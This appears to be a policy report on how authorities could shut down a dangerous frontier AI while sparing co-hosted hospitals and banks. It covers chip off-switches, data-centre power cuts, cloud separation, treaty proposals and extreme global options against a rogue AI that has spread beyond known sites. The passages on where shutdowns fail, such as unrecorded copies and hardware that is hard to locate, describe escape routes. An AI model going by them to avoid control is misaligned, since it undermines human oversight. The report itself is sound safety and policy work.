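Trials of flexible AI power use come closer to selective control. In May 2025, the startup Emerald AI worked with local utilities to test software on a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Each job had a label that set how much the software could slow it, from not at all to about half speed. When demand on the grid was near its peak, the software slowed or paused the more flexible jobs and protected the rest.

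Emerald AI and its partners reported that the cluster used 25 percent less power for three hours and that every job stayed within its limit. Google has described a similar arrangement in Omaha, where it reduced power for machine-learning work during three grid events in 2024.

These trials show that an operator can respond to a request for less power by treating jobs on the same machines differently, but not that it can stop a dangerous model. The Phoenix cluster was tiny compared with those that train frontier AI, everyone involved was cooperating, and a cluster at three-quarters power is still working. The priorities might also be wrong for an emergency, because a developer would probably protect its newest model, already serving customers, and that may be the one to stop. The priority labels would still help if an authorized person could override them, because they record which job is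 running where.

### Off-switches inside the chip

Researchers have proposed putting the shutdown switch in the chip, where it would work regardless of who controls the building or its generators. The proposals differ mainly in how much information the chip needs about the computation it is running.

The simplest way to disable chips is an expiring license. The chip works only while it holds a digitally signed permission, and it stops or slows down when the permission runs out. An authority shuts the chip down by not renewing its license, so the authority doesn't have to reach the chip during the emergency. The drawback is that chips keep running until their licenses expire. If licenses last 30 days and expire on staggered dates, the average chip would run for another 15 days after renewals stopped. One-hour licenses would reduce the average to 30 minutes, but then a licensing service outage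 of more than an hour would stop every chip that relied on the service.

An embedded off-switch makes such a license harder to bypass. In James Petrie's 2025 design, each chip contains thousands of small security blocks that independently check for a valid license. An attacker who disabled one would still have to get past all the others. The blocks also generate random numbers that each new license must match, so nobody can reuse an old one.

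Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a more ambitious approach, place a second, secure processor alongside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor monitors what goes in and out of the chip and enforces rules that authorized parties can update later. Unlike a circuit breaker, it could in principle block a very large training run while letting smaller jobs continue.

Licenses and embedded switches can disable individual chips, but they don't identify which model a chip is running. To stop one model, the authority would still need the developer's or host's records of where it was running.

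*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave hardware-enabled mechanisms a "low" readiness grade, meaning they lacked even working prototypes, and gave data-center-level controls a "high" one. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. The grades were preliminary, and work has continued since, but a new chip typically takes years to go from design to large-scale production. Even a good prototype in 2026 would not change the millions of AI chips already installed.

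Barnett and colleagues also consider shutdown technically fairly straightforward while a dangerous system is confined to data centers. They say it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down if it had spread to personal computers. They suggest further research into approaches that include switching off parts of the electrical grid, which would directly cut power to hospitals.

### Is a built-in switch a security hole?

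Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for frontier AI, opposes built-in switches. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that a kill switch would create a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper Chip, a US government plan in the 1990s to give encrypted phones a built-in way for officials to listen in. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber wrote that features for wiping a lost phone are different because the owner controls them.

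The company also had a commercial reason to say this, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned it to explain alleged backdoors in chips it sold in China, and a mandatory switch would have made its denials harder to believe.

Supporters of chip controls reply that a switch need not be secret. Outside experts could examine a published design, which was much harder with the Clipper Chip because its encryption method was classified. Designers could also require several organizations to approve a shutdown, so one stolen key wouldn't be enough. AI chips already depend on software digitally signed by the manufacturer. Anyone who stole the signing keys might be able to disable chips today, which suggests a switch would add to an existing risk.

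These replies reduce the danger but leave a serious risk of collateral disruption. Breakers fail one building at a time, whereas a flaw in a switch built into every chip could affect thousands of buildings at once, in many countries, along with any hospital or bank that used the same chips. Requiring several approvals protects against one kind of theft, but it slows action and makes it easier for an outage to block renewals. The case for chip-level switches is therefore strongest where an operator might refuse to cooperate, because at a cooperative site breakers and remote rack switches do the same job with much less new risk.

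### One site, level by level

A hypothetical site shows how much the choice of level matters. Its computers use 100 MW, excluding cooling. One developer rents all of cluster A, which uses 60 MW split equally among three halls. Another developer's cluster B uses 15 MW. General hosting, which includes a hospital group's records system, uses the remaining 25 MW.

The model to be stopped uses 30 MW of cluster A to answer customers' requests. It fills hall 1 and half of hall 2. A single training job uses cluster A's other 30 MW, in the rest of hall 2 and all of hall 3. The site has two buildings, each with its own backup generators. Building 1 contains halls 1 and 2 and the general hosting, and building 2 contains hall 3 and cluster B.

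Every action that stops the model also cuts off its users, so the last column lists only other losses.

| Action | Does the model stop? | Computing power switched off | What else is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one customer's account or key | Only for that customer | Almost none | That customer's access to other models through the same account or key |
| Refuse all requests for the model | It stops answering, but copies stay loaded | Almost none | Nothing |
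| Cancel the model's jobs and block restarts | Yes | None, but the 30 MW falls to idle levels | Nothing |
| Shut down the servers it runs on | Yes | About 30 MW | Nothing, if no other job uses them |
| Suspend the developer's cloud account | Yes, once its servers stop | About 60 MW | The training job, and perhaps logs that investigators need |
| Disconnect cluster A from outside networks | No, but it is isolated | None | Outside access to the training job |
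| Switch off the model's racks | Yes | 30 MW | Nothing |
| Cut power to halls 1 and 2 | Yes | 40 MW | The training job, which loses a third of its chips |
| Cut power to all of cluster A | Yes | 60 MW | The training job |
| Cut all power to building 1 | Yes | 65 MW | The training job and all general hosting, including the hospital system |
| Cut only the site's grid connection | No, if the generators start | None at first | Nothing at first, but every tenant depends on generator fuel |
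| Cut the grid connection and all backup power | Yes | 100 MW | The training job, cluster B and all general hosting, including the hospital system |
| Stop renewing licenses for the model's chips, if they had such a control | Yes, when the licenses expire | Up to 30 MW | Nothing, if the records of which chips it uses are correct |

The amount of power cut is a poor measure of harm. Cutting power to halls 1 and 2 removes only 10 MW from the training job but halts the whole job, though the developer might lose less than an hour of work if it has a recent saved copy. Cutting power to building 1 removes only 5 MW more than cutting power to all of cluster A, but it takes the hospital's records offline.

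The example assumes that every switch works and that the records are right. If the model's copies had spread into hall 3, the rack-level cut in the table would miss some of them, and so would a cut to all of building 1. An operator who didn't know where the copies were might have to turn off all of cluster A. That would still spare the hospital as long as each hall had its own breakers and the cooling stayed on.

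If the halls had no breakers of their own, a building would be the smallest unit the operator could cut by hand. Swapping two tenants could have avoided much of that problem. If hall 3 were in building 1 and the general hosting were in building 2, cutting power to building 1 would stop all 60 MW of cluster A and leave the hospital's computers running.

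## Ways to keep frontier AI apart from critical-service hosting

Moving the hospital's computers into building 2 would protect them from an emergency in cluster A, but it would put them in the same building as cluster B, which belongs to another AI developer. How well a separation works depends on what the two sides still share. A hospital and an AI developer can have separate accounts but draw power through the same breaker, or be in different cities but depend on the same software for staff logins.

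### From separate accounts to separate clouds

Separate accounts are the weakest form of separation. The cloud company's software isolates each customer's data, passwords and private network, but different customers' programs may run on the same server. Separate accounts therefore protect the hospital only if suspending the developer's account is enough to end the emergency. Separate accounts also help within one organization. If a hospital group ran an experimental AI project and its patient records under a single account, a suspension like the one that hit Railway would stop both.

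If a frontier AI runs on its own hosts, as developers usually arrange already, operators can shut those hosts down without stopping other customers' virtual machines. But the AI's hosts may still share a storage system with other customers' hosts, as well as a rack's power circuits and network switch. Programs that check logins, store conversations or run web searches for the model are often less separate than the model itself, because they don't need AI chips and so tend to run on ordinary servers alongside other customers' work.

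A separate cluster often has its own storage too. If its outside links carry only its own traffic, an operator can disconnect it without interrupting the hospital's traffic. The cluster still shares power and cooling with the rest of the hall.

If the AI runs in a separate hall with its own breakers, an operator can cut the AI's power by hand. The halls usually still share the building's main breakers, generators and cooling plant, and the room where network cables enter the building.

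Separate buildings remove most of these links. This is also the first level of separation at which someone who doesn't know the internal wiring can turn off the AI without much risk to the hospital. The buildings may still share a substation, grid connection, chilled-water plant or network cable trench, so ordering the utility to disconnect the site would affect both.

Separate sites usually have their own substations, but they may share the regional grid and long-distance network lines. If they belong to the same cloud region, they generally share a control plane too. Customers may not realize how close the connection is, because cloud companies rarely tell them which of a zone's data centers holds their servers.

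The last step is to separate the control planes and the power supplies. Distance alone doesn't achieve this, because a hospital's servers may share a control plane with an AI cluster a thousand kilometers away. A hospital that owns its servers and rents only floor space has its own management software, even if an AI cluster occupies the next hall. To be fully separate, the hospital needs its own systems for logging in, looking up network addresses, and starting and monitoring machines. It also needs a grid connection and generators that operators can leave alone when they shut down the AI. Even then, both sides may run the same software, buy diesel from the same supplier and call on the same engineers.

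### The AWS outage of October 2025

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs throughout AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. The failure also caused problems in regions on other continents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a software fault in the automation that maintains the database's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses.

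AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates these entries, one in each of three availability zones. One copy fell far behind and overwrote the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists at the time, then deleted that old list. This left the database's name with no address, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand because the automation couldn't. Running copies in three zones would have protected AWS against losing a building, but not against this fault, which arose from how the copies interacted when updating the same entry.

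AWS restored the directory after just over two and a half hours, but customers couldn't start new virtual machines normally for another eleven. Each physical server holds a kind of lease, which it renews by checking in every few minutes with the software that manages it. The check-ins depended on the database, so leases expired across the region. When the database came back, so many servers needed new leases at once that the requests timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted the management software in stages, then had to clear a backlog of network settings.

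Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout, so a hospital that already had enough of them running could have kept operating. Other services did worse. For example, people calling companies that use Amazon Connect, AWS's call-center service, got busy tones, error messages or silence.

The fault could also have interfered with a shutdown. According to AWS, a server whose lease had expired needed a new lease before the virtual machines on it could change state. Stopping a virtual machine is a change of state, so an engineer who tried to shut down an AI model by stopping its virtual machines during the outage might have failed.

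Some customers had trouble even though they ran nothing in Northern Virginia. People using certain kinds of login got errors when they tried to reach the management console in other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one kind of login couldn't run queries on Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia wherever the customers were, which AWS called a defect. AWS's support center moved to another region as planned, but it then received invalid account information from another system and locked out legitimate customers.

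Shutting down an AI by cutting its power would be unlikely to damage a region's directory. But if engineers no longer trusted the control plane in the AI's region and had to isolate it, staff at a hospital elsewhere might be unable to log in even though the hospital's servers were still running. Engineers can look for such links in system diagrams, but a diagram of the intended design wouldn't have shown the Redshift defect. A more reliable check is to cut the hospital's side off from the AI's side during a planned test and see whether staff can still log in, start a server and restore a backup.

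AWS also turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it had a fix, which suggests that other regions were running the same software. Two separate control planes can therefore share a flaw. They probably wouldn't fail at the same moment, but engineers might have to take both out of service to repair them.

### Government clouds

Cloud companies already run separate control planes for some customers. Amazon opened the first region of GovCloud in 2011, for US government agencies and contractors with sensitive data. GovCloud has its own data centers and login system, so an ordinary AWS login doesn't work there. Microsoft runs a similar government cloud. Amazon also has regions for classified work that are cut off from the public internet.

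GovCloud isn't completely separate from the rest of AWS. Amazon links each GovCloud account to an ordinary AWS account for billing and support. Still, it is the best evidence that a large company can run a cloud of this kind for years and that customers will use it.

Amazon built GovCloud to satisfy rules about who may handle government data. Any help it gave in an AI shutdown would be incidental and limited, because government clouds offer AI models too. A ministry's records could end up in the same region as a frontier model, under the same control plane. GovCloud has no rule against hosting frontier AI, and a cloud meant to protect critical services in an AI emergency would need one.

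### Plans to concentrate AI chips

Other proposals would relocate AI computing instead of critical services such as a hospital's. Barnett and colleagues list centralizing AI computing in a small number of secure, registered data centers among the measures that would let governments halt dangerous AI. They reason that an authority has to know where the chips are before it can inspect them or shut them down. They rate the measure's technical readiness as "medium", so it would take significant effort to carry out.

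Shutdown is one of the purposes of this proposal. The paper's appendix on emergencies covers finding the hardware, limiting an AI's access to more of it, and last-resort measures. It also recommends fail-safes in systems such as stock markets and power grids, so that harm caused by an AI doesn't cascade. But protecting the other tenants of a data center that a government shuts down is not one of the proposal's purposes, and the appendix doesn't discuss them.

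The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and colleagues work, later turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require countries to put every large group of AI chips in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would also "aim to avoid" keeping other computers in these facilities, except those that support the AI chips.

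That clause comes close to the physical separation a targeted shutdown needs, but its purpose is verification. Inspectors could more easily check how the chips are being used if the building held little else. Scher and colleagues compare it to START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which barred the two sides from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. They concede that this separation isn't strictly necessary, and note that AI chips often share buildings with other computers and that moving them might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building.

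That concession seems reasonable for verification alone, but it would cause serious problems in an emergency. Inspectors can learn to monitor a mixed building, but monitoring doesn't give each tenant a separate power feed. The case for concentrating chips may also weaken. Scher and colleagues expected that chips that outsiders could monitor securely from a distance might take two to five more years to develop, after which the chips might not have to be in declared facilities. A hospital with systems hosted beside those chips would still need protection from a power cut.

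The draft treaty could also make shutdowns more common. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that a facility would have to shut down if nobody could verify what its chips were doing. In a mixed building, a technical dispute with inspectors could then take the hospital offline, even if no AI had done anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues' claim that data centers can likely be shut down "without much collateral damage" is plausible for a building that holds only AI, but much less so for the mixed buildings that their notes describe as common.

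The 16-chip threshold creates a different problem for hospitals. The draft gives three servers in one building, each with eight H100s, as an example of a cluster large enough to count. If a hospital group used three such servers to analyze scans, the servers would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues expect owners of small clusters to move them into larger data centers and use them remotely. The hospital's records would then be safe from an AI shutdown, but its scan analysis would run in a building full of other people's AI, so cutting off the building would stop it. A rule written for shutdown would sort workloads by how dangerous they are and who depends on them, as well as by chip type.

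Under the draft, each country would keep a register of its large groups of AI chips, listing their location, type, number and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days. In an emergency, an official could use the register to identify which buildings to ask about. Concentrating the chips would also make them easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the word "destroy" at that point, and an attack raises legal questions that an ordinary power cut doesn't.

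### Facilities built to prevent theft

Frontier AI might also move into separate buildings for security reasons. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. In 2024 RAND, a US research organization, defined five security levels for protecting weights, with the fifth meant to withstand the most capable governments. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company then met even the third level, which would probably stop cybercrime groups and malicious insiders. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has been working out what a data center would need to reach the fifth.

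RAND's recommendations included keeping all copies of a model's weights on a few closely monitored systems, limiting how fast data can leave those systems, and using isolated networks for the most sensitive work. RAND proposed these measures to prevent theft, but they would also help with a shutdown. An operator who knows where every copy is can stop them all, and a model on an isolated network has few connections to cut. A high-security facility would also be unlikely to rent space to critical services such as hospitals.

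Strong security could make a shutdown harder too. A building designed to keep out foreign spies may also block an official sent to open the circuit breakers. Its computers would reject most outside commands, and it would probably have ample backup power. Someone inside therefore needs the authority to turn the AI off, and a second person should be able to do it if the first refuses.

Belfield describes a more ambitious version, in which the United States and its allies would pool their frontier training in facilities with extensive security controls. The aims are legitimacy, safety and protection against misuse. Belfield estimates that the largest training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. A site that size would contain little except AI even if no rule required the separation.

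Training may therefore end up largely separate for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Inference is harder to separate because it runs on many scattered copies of a model, which would be hard to fit into a few highly secured buildings. The fifth security level seems better suited to models that are in training or unreleased. A separation rule for models already in public use would have to apply to ordinary cloud regions, which also host critical services.

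### If the AI is running somewhere else

Housing frontier AI in separate buildings helps only if the dangerous system is confined to them. If copies also run in an ordinary cloud region beside a hospital's servers, cutting off the AI building leaves those copies running, and shutting down the region to stop them could disrupt the hospital too.

This can happen even when everything works as intended, because developers spread their finished models across regions and clouds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft focuses on preventing dangerous training, and that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures.

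In its ordinary work, an AI agent may also log in to other companies' services and start programs there. Cutting off the model stops it from giving new instructions, but those programs may keep running until someone finds and stops them.

The hardest case is a copy that isn't in anyone's records. Barnett and colleagues say that finding the hardware a rogue AI is using could be very difficult or effectively impossible. They suggest its internet address as a possible lead. An address usually identifies a company, which then has to match it to a customer and a server at a particular time, using logs it may not have kept. Even if the company finds the server, it may not be able to tell which model is running there. The treaty's register would have the same gap because it would list chips, not the models running on them.

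Officials may also disagree about who is responsible. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to attribute the attack correctly, because the attribution would shape how other countries responded. A government that wrongly blamed a foreign rival might waste its first hours on the wrong data centers.

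Some of the hardware might be in countries that have not separated frontier AI from critical-service hosting. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter and detect dangerous projects in countries outside its agreement. That would reduce the number of places to search. But a large project under construction is much easier to detect than one running copy of a finished model. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but that clusters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

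The objection is sound, but separation is still useful, and it can be even more valuable when the model's location is uncertain. In the earlier example, cutting power to a mixed building did 20 units of harm to the neighbors and a more selective cut did 1. Suppose an operator knows that the model is in one of five buildings but can't tell which. If all five hold only AI and each cut does 1 unit of harm, turning them all off does 5 units of harm. If all five are mixed, it does 100. These figures leave out the harm to AI customers in the four wrong buildings, which could be large.

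The method also depends on knowing that the model isn't in the buildings reserved for critical services. A rule alone can't establish this, so someone has to check regularly that those buildings contain no large groups of AI chips and that developers haven't put copies of the model there for convenience. Smaller models that run on ordinary servers would be harder to exclude, though frontier models usually need AI chips to run at a useful speed.

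### The global options

If an AI were running in many unknown places, the remaining options would be extreme. Vermeer (2025) examined three such options for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe, and considers only measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach.

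One way to shut down AI in an emergency is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody can be sure how much equipment they would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. The power grid is more exposed, so the pulses could black out hospitals while leaving many of the AI's servers intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

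Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet by disrupting the systems that direct its traffic or by physically disconnecting the exchange points where networks meet. The internet has no central switch. It has more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables, built or planned. Most of the large network operators that might need to cooperate are probably outside the United States. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and the communications people would need to organize a response. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI, and someone would still have to remove it from each machine.

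The third option is to release other AI programs, either to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to find and delete it. This could do less damage than the other two options, and Vermeer considers it more likely to work. But the programs are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. Limiting their independence could reduce that risk but might leave them unable to defeat a capable AI.

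Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that preventing such spread is therefore especially important. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, so the study doesn't show how well they would work. But Vermeer does say that when officials can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than using an electromagnetic pulse.

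Of those two choices, cutting power to a region would harm hospitals far more, unless the AI sites had their own grid connections and the utility could switch them off individually. Vermeer recommends planning with partners before a crisis so they can respond quickly at the local, regional and national levels. For data centers, such a plan would have to record which buildings hold frontier AI, who can turn each one off at any hour, and which critical services would then lose power or management software.

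## What separation would cost and who would accept it

Most of the cost of separating frontier AI from critical services would probably come from inference (answering requests), some of which runs in the same cloud regions as ordinary hosting. Most of the largest training runs probably already take place on data center campuses that hold little else, so keeping hospital and bank systems off those campuses would cost almost nothing.

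### Where frontier training runs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gathered public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. The power needs of the leading systems doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, three times as much as the whole hypothetical site described earlier. Each system counted was on a single campus, but the paper doesn't report what else was on those campuses. It estimates that its data cover only 10 to 20 percent of AI computing capacity.

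More recent figures come from *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company documents. In November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 AI data centers, whose computers could draw 15.1 gigawatts. In September, it covered 86, which it estimated held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power.

The largest site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 MW for computing alone, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows. Amazon owns it, and Anthropic is probably the only user or by far the main one, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

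These figures show how concentrated AI chips are, but they don't show that the chips are housed separately from ordinary servers. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they run AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and are close together, usually within 10 kilometers. Some of those buildings could also contain ordinary servers.

Microsoft is clearer about what its newest AI sites are for. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a manager in its cloud business, contrasts a traditional data center, which runs millions of separate applications for many customers, with the company's Fairwater sites, which work together on one enormous job. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* also describes the Atlanta site as designed for frontier models, not mixed cloud work. The separation may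 not extend to software, because Microsoft says the site is closely integrated with Azure, its general cloud, and the two may therefore share parts of a control plane.

Google mixes AI chips and ordinary servers more. Its data centers around Columbus, Ohio, have more than 1,000 MW of capacity, of which about 500 MW is for AI, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. That total covers several campuses, so the two may still be in different buildings.

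A site's purpose can also change. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Its power capacity was due to grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. If a company that rents data center space to hospitals converted a site in the same way, hospitals already using that site could end up sharing it with frontier AI.

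### Where inference runs

Large AI campuses also do a lot of inference. In May 2026, SpaceXAI, which trains its own frontier models, agreed to let Anthropic use its Colossus 1 campus (formerly Colossus). Anthropic planned to use the chips to serve subscribers to its chatbot, Claude (SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026)). So inference, at least for a consumer chatbot, doesn't have to run beside the customer's other software.

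It's hard to say how much AI computing goes to inference, but about half seems a reasonable guess for frontier developers in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research, including training. Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. In April 2026, Futurum (2026), a market research firm, attributed 41.4 percent of spending on "AI platforms" infrastructure to training and the rest to inference, but the spending it counted totaled only about $40 billion, a small part of the market.

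Only some of that inference goes through general clouds. Epoch AI estimates that running Claude for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Since less than half of Anthropic's computing went to inference, those customers accounted for at least a fifth of its inference. Epoch AI's high estimate for OpenAI is that Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for Microsoft customers with a quarter as much computing as OpenAI used in total. If half of OpenAI's own computing went to inference, Microsoft's share would be at most a third of the two companies' combined inference with OpenAI's models.

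These shares are rough and don't show which buildings the models run in. A model in the same cloud region as a hospital's records may be in the next rack or 50 kilometers away. The developers may also run their own inference in those regions, because they rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies.

Control over these copies also varies. Anthropic pays for the computing that cloud companies use to run Claude, so it would probably bear some of the cost of moving Claude. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's copies under the arrangement in force until 2026, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from them. OpenAI would have little reason to pay to move those copies and might have no power to order the move.

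### What sharing saves

Sharing equipment saves money when workloads peak at different times. Suppose one workload needs 60 units of computing by day and 30 at night, while another needs 20 by day and 50 at night. Together they never need more than 80 units. In separate facilities, each needs enough equipment for its own peak, for a total of 110 units, or 37.5 percent more. If both peaked at the same hour, they would need 110 units whether or not they shared equipment.

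The saving also depends on both workloads being able to use the same machines. A hospital's database can't make much use of an idle AI chip, and a frontier model would run very slowly on the hospital's servers. Separating them therefore wastes little computing capacity. They can usefully share only the building's generators, cooling, network lines and staff, which cost far less than the AI chips.

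Google's engineers measured how many machines sharing saves in ordinary computing. Borg, the company's software for assigning work to machines, manages them in large groups called cells. The engineers took records of the work running in 15 cells in October 2014 and simulated removing machines until the work no longer fit. They then repeated the simulation with "production" work, such as services people use directly, in one cell and everything else in another. The separate cells needed 20 to 30 percent more machines in the median case. Production services reserve spare capacity for rare surges, and in a shared cell other jobs can use it the rest of the time.

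Giving each large internal user a separate cell required even more machines, an extra 20 to 150 percent in the five cells the engineers tested. Google still kept its cells independent rather than merging all its machines into one pool, mainly so that a mistake or fault in one cell would not spread to others. The reason for separating AI computing from a hospital's is much the same.

AI chips can stand idle much more of the time. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a service on which the Chinese company Alibaba offers hundreds of AI models. About 94 percent of the models received only 1.35 percent of the requests but tied up 17.7 percent of the chips, because each model needed its own chips in case a request came in. The paper's system lets models take turns on a chip, switching even in the middle of an answer.

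In a trial with real customers, pooling cut the number of chips needed to serve 47 models from 1,192 to 213, a saving of 82 percent. But a typical model in the trial received a request only about every 27 seconds, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. A popular frontier model keeps its chips much busier, so pooling would save less.

For busier services, *SageServe* (2025) reports a 25 percent reduction in chip-hours on a week of real traffic with more than 10 million requests. The system sent less urgent requests to chips that had little urgent work, and it moved capacity between regions as demand changed. A rule confining frontier models to a few buildings could lose some of that saving if the buildings were in the wrong regions.

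None of these experiments measured the cost of separating frontier AI from critical services. Google's compared different kinds of ordinary work inside one company. Alibaba's pooled AI workloads with each other, so a building that held only AI could keep the entire saving. Either figure would greatly overstate the cost of moving a hospital's servers to a neighboring building.

Pooling makes a narrow shutdown harder. If several models take turns on the same chips, cutting power to a rack stops all of them, and only software can stop one while the others keep running.

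### Why cloud companies might refuse

The strongest commercial objection to separation is probably delay. Computing is scarce, and by May 2026 the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second SpaceXAI site. In this market, a cloud company with a powered, half-empty hall beside a hospital's servers will want to fill it with AI chips right away.

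Waiting could be expensive. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion, or roughly $23 million per MW. At that price, the 60 MW cluster A in the earlier example would cost about $1.4 billion. If its owner expected the chips to last five years, each idle month would waste about $23 million, and a year spent moving other tenants out would waste $280 million.

Customers also want AI close to their data. A bank that keeps its records in one cloud region may prefer to use a model there so that it has fewer transfers to secure and pay for. In some countries, the law may prohibit it from sending the records abroad. These are good reasons not to concentrate all inference on a few distant campuses, but they don't rule out a separate building in the same region.

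Network delay (latency) is a weaker objection at that distance. Light takes about a thousandth of a second to travel through 100 kilometers of optical fiber and back. Alibaba's targets allowed 10 seconds for the first piece of an answer and a tenth of a second for each piece after that. Some programs exchange so many messages with a model that small delays add up, but most users wouldn't notice the move.

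Cloud companies also value chips that can switch between jobs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that lets the company move different kinds of AI work among its sites to keep the chips busy. Requiring separate buildings for training and inference would reduce some of that flexibility, but keeping both apart from hospitals' computer systems would not, since the same AI building could still do either.

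Another worry is that demand may fall. Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing, but its customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn's (2026) report on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If an AI developer cut back, a host that had promised to keep its building for AI could be left with empty halls. The promise could allow the host to bring in ordinary tenants after removing the frontier AI.

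### Why they might separate anyway

The best commercial reason to separate is that AI chips and hospital servers need different buildings. Microsoft's Fairwater sites draw about 140 kilowatts per rack, more than ten times as much as a typical rack of ordinary servers, and use liquid cooling. A company that puts both in one building has to install two cooling systems or pay for one that can handle both.

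Their needs for backup power may differ even more. At its Atlanta site, Microsoft left out on-site generation, uninterruptible power supplies and duplicate power feeds for the AI chips, which it says saved money and time. It expects the grid there to be capable of 99.99 percent availability, or about 53 minutes without power in an average year. A training job can stop until power returns, but a hospital needs its records during a blackout. Installing full backup for both would eliminate the savings.

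This choice also makes the AI easier to shut down. Cutting the grid connection at Atlanta would probably stop the chips quickly, because they have no backup generators.

Some AI developers may separate from other tenants by moving into their own buildings. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A developer that builds for its own use has little reason to take a hospital as a tenant, and it may want the building to itself to protect its models from theft.

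Insurance could add some pressure to separate. Business insurance in the United States often covers a government-ordered closure only if physical damage nearby led to the order, so a payment company that lost its servers in an AI shutdown might get nothing. Its insurer could offer cover if the company kept its servers in a building without frontier AI. But insurers have almost no record of such shutdowns to base a price on, so insurance is unlikely to change many decisions soon.

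Some customers already pay for isolation, mainly to protect against spying and technical interference. Some governments use separate clouds, for example, and some banks rent servers that no other customer shares. A customer worried about AI shutdowns would have to check other things, such as whether its servers share breakers and generators with a frontier cluster.

### Who would pay

A cloud company could sell hosting in buildings without frontier AI at a higher price. Suppose a hospital group pays $2 million a year for hosting, hosting in such a building costs 10 percent more, and losing its servers in an AI shutdown would cost it $20 million. The extra $200,000 a year is worth paying only if the group expects such a shutdown more often than once in 100 years, so it might reasonably decide to spend the money on other needs, such as nurses.

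That calculation includes only the hospital's own losses. Separation would also protect patients, who would bear much of the harm if the hospital were cut off, and it would let a government act against a dangerous AI without cutting off the hospital. Because these benefits don't appear in hospitals' budgets, hospitals would probably buy less separation than the public needs.

The AI developer could afford separation more easily. In the earlier example, $200,000 is less than 0.1% of the yearly cost of cluster A's chips. Charging the developer is also arguably fairer if its cluster arrived after the hospital. But developers are unlikely to volunteer to pay, because they mostly want to avoid outages of their own clusters.

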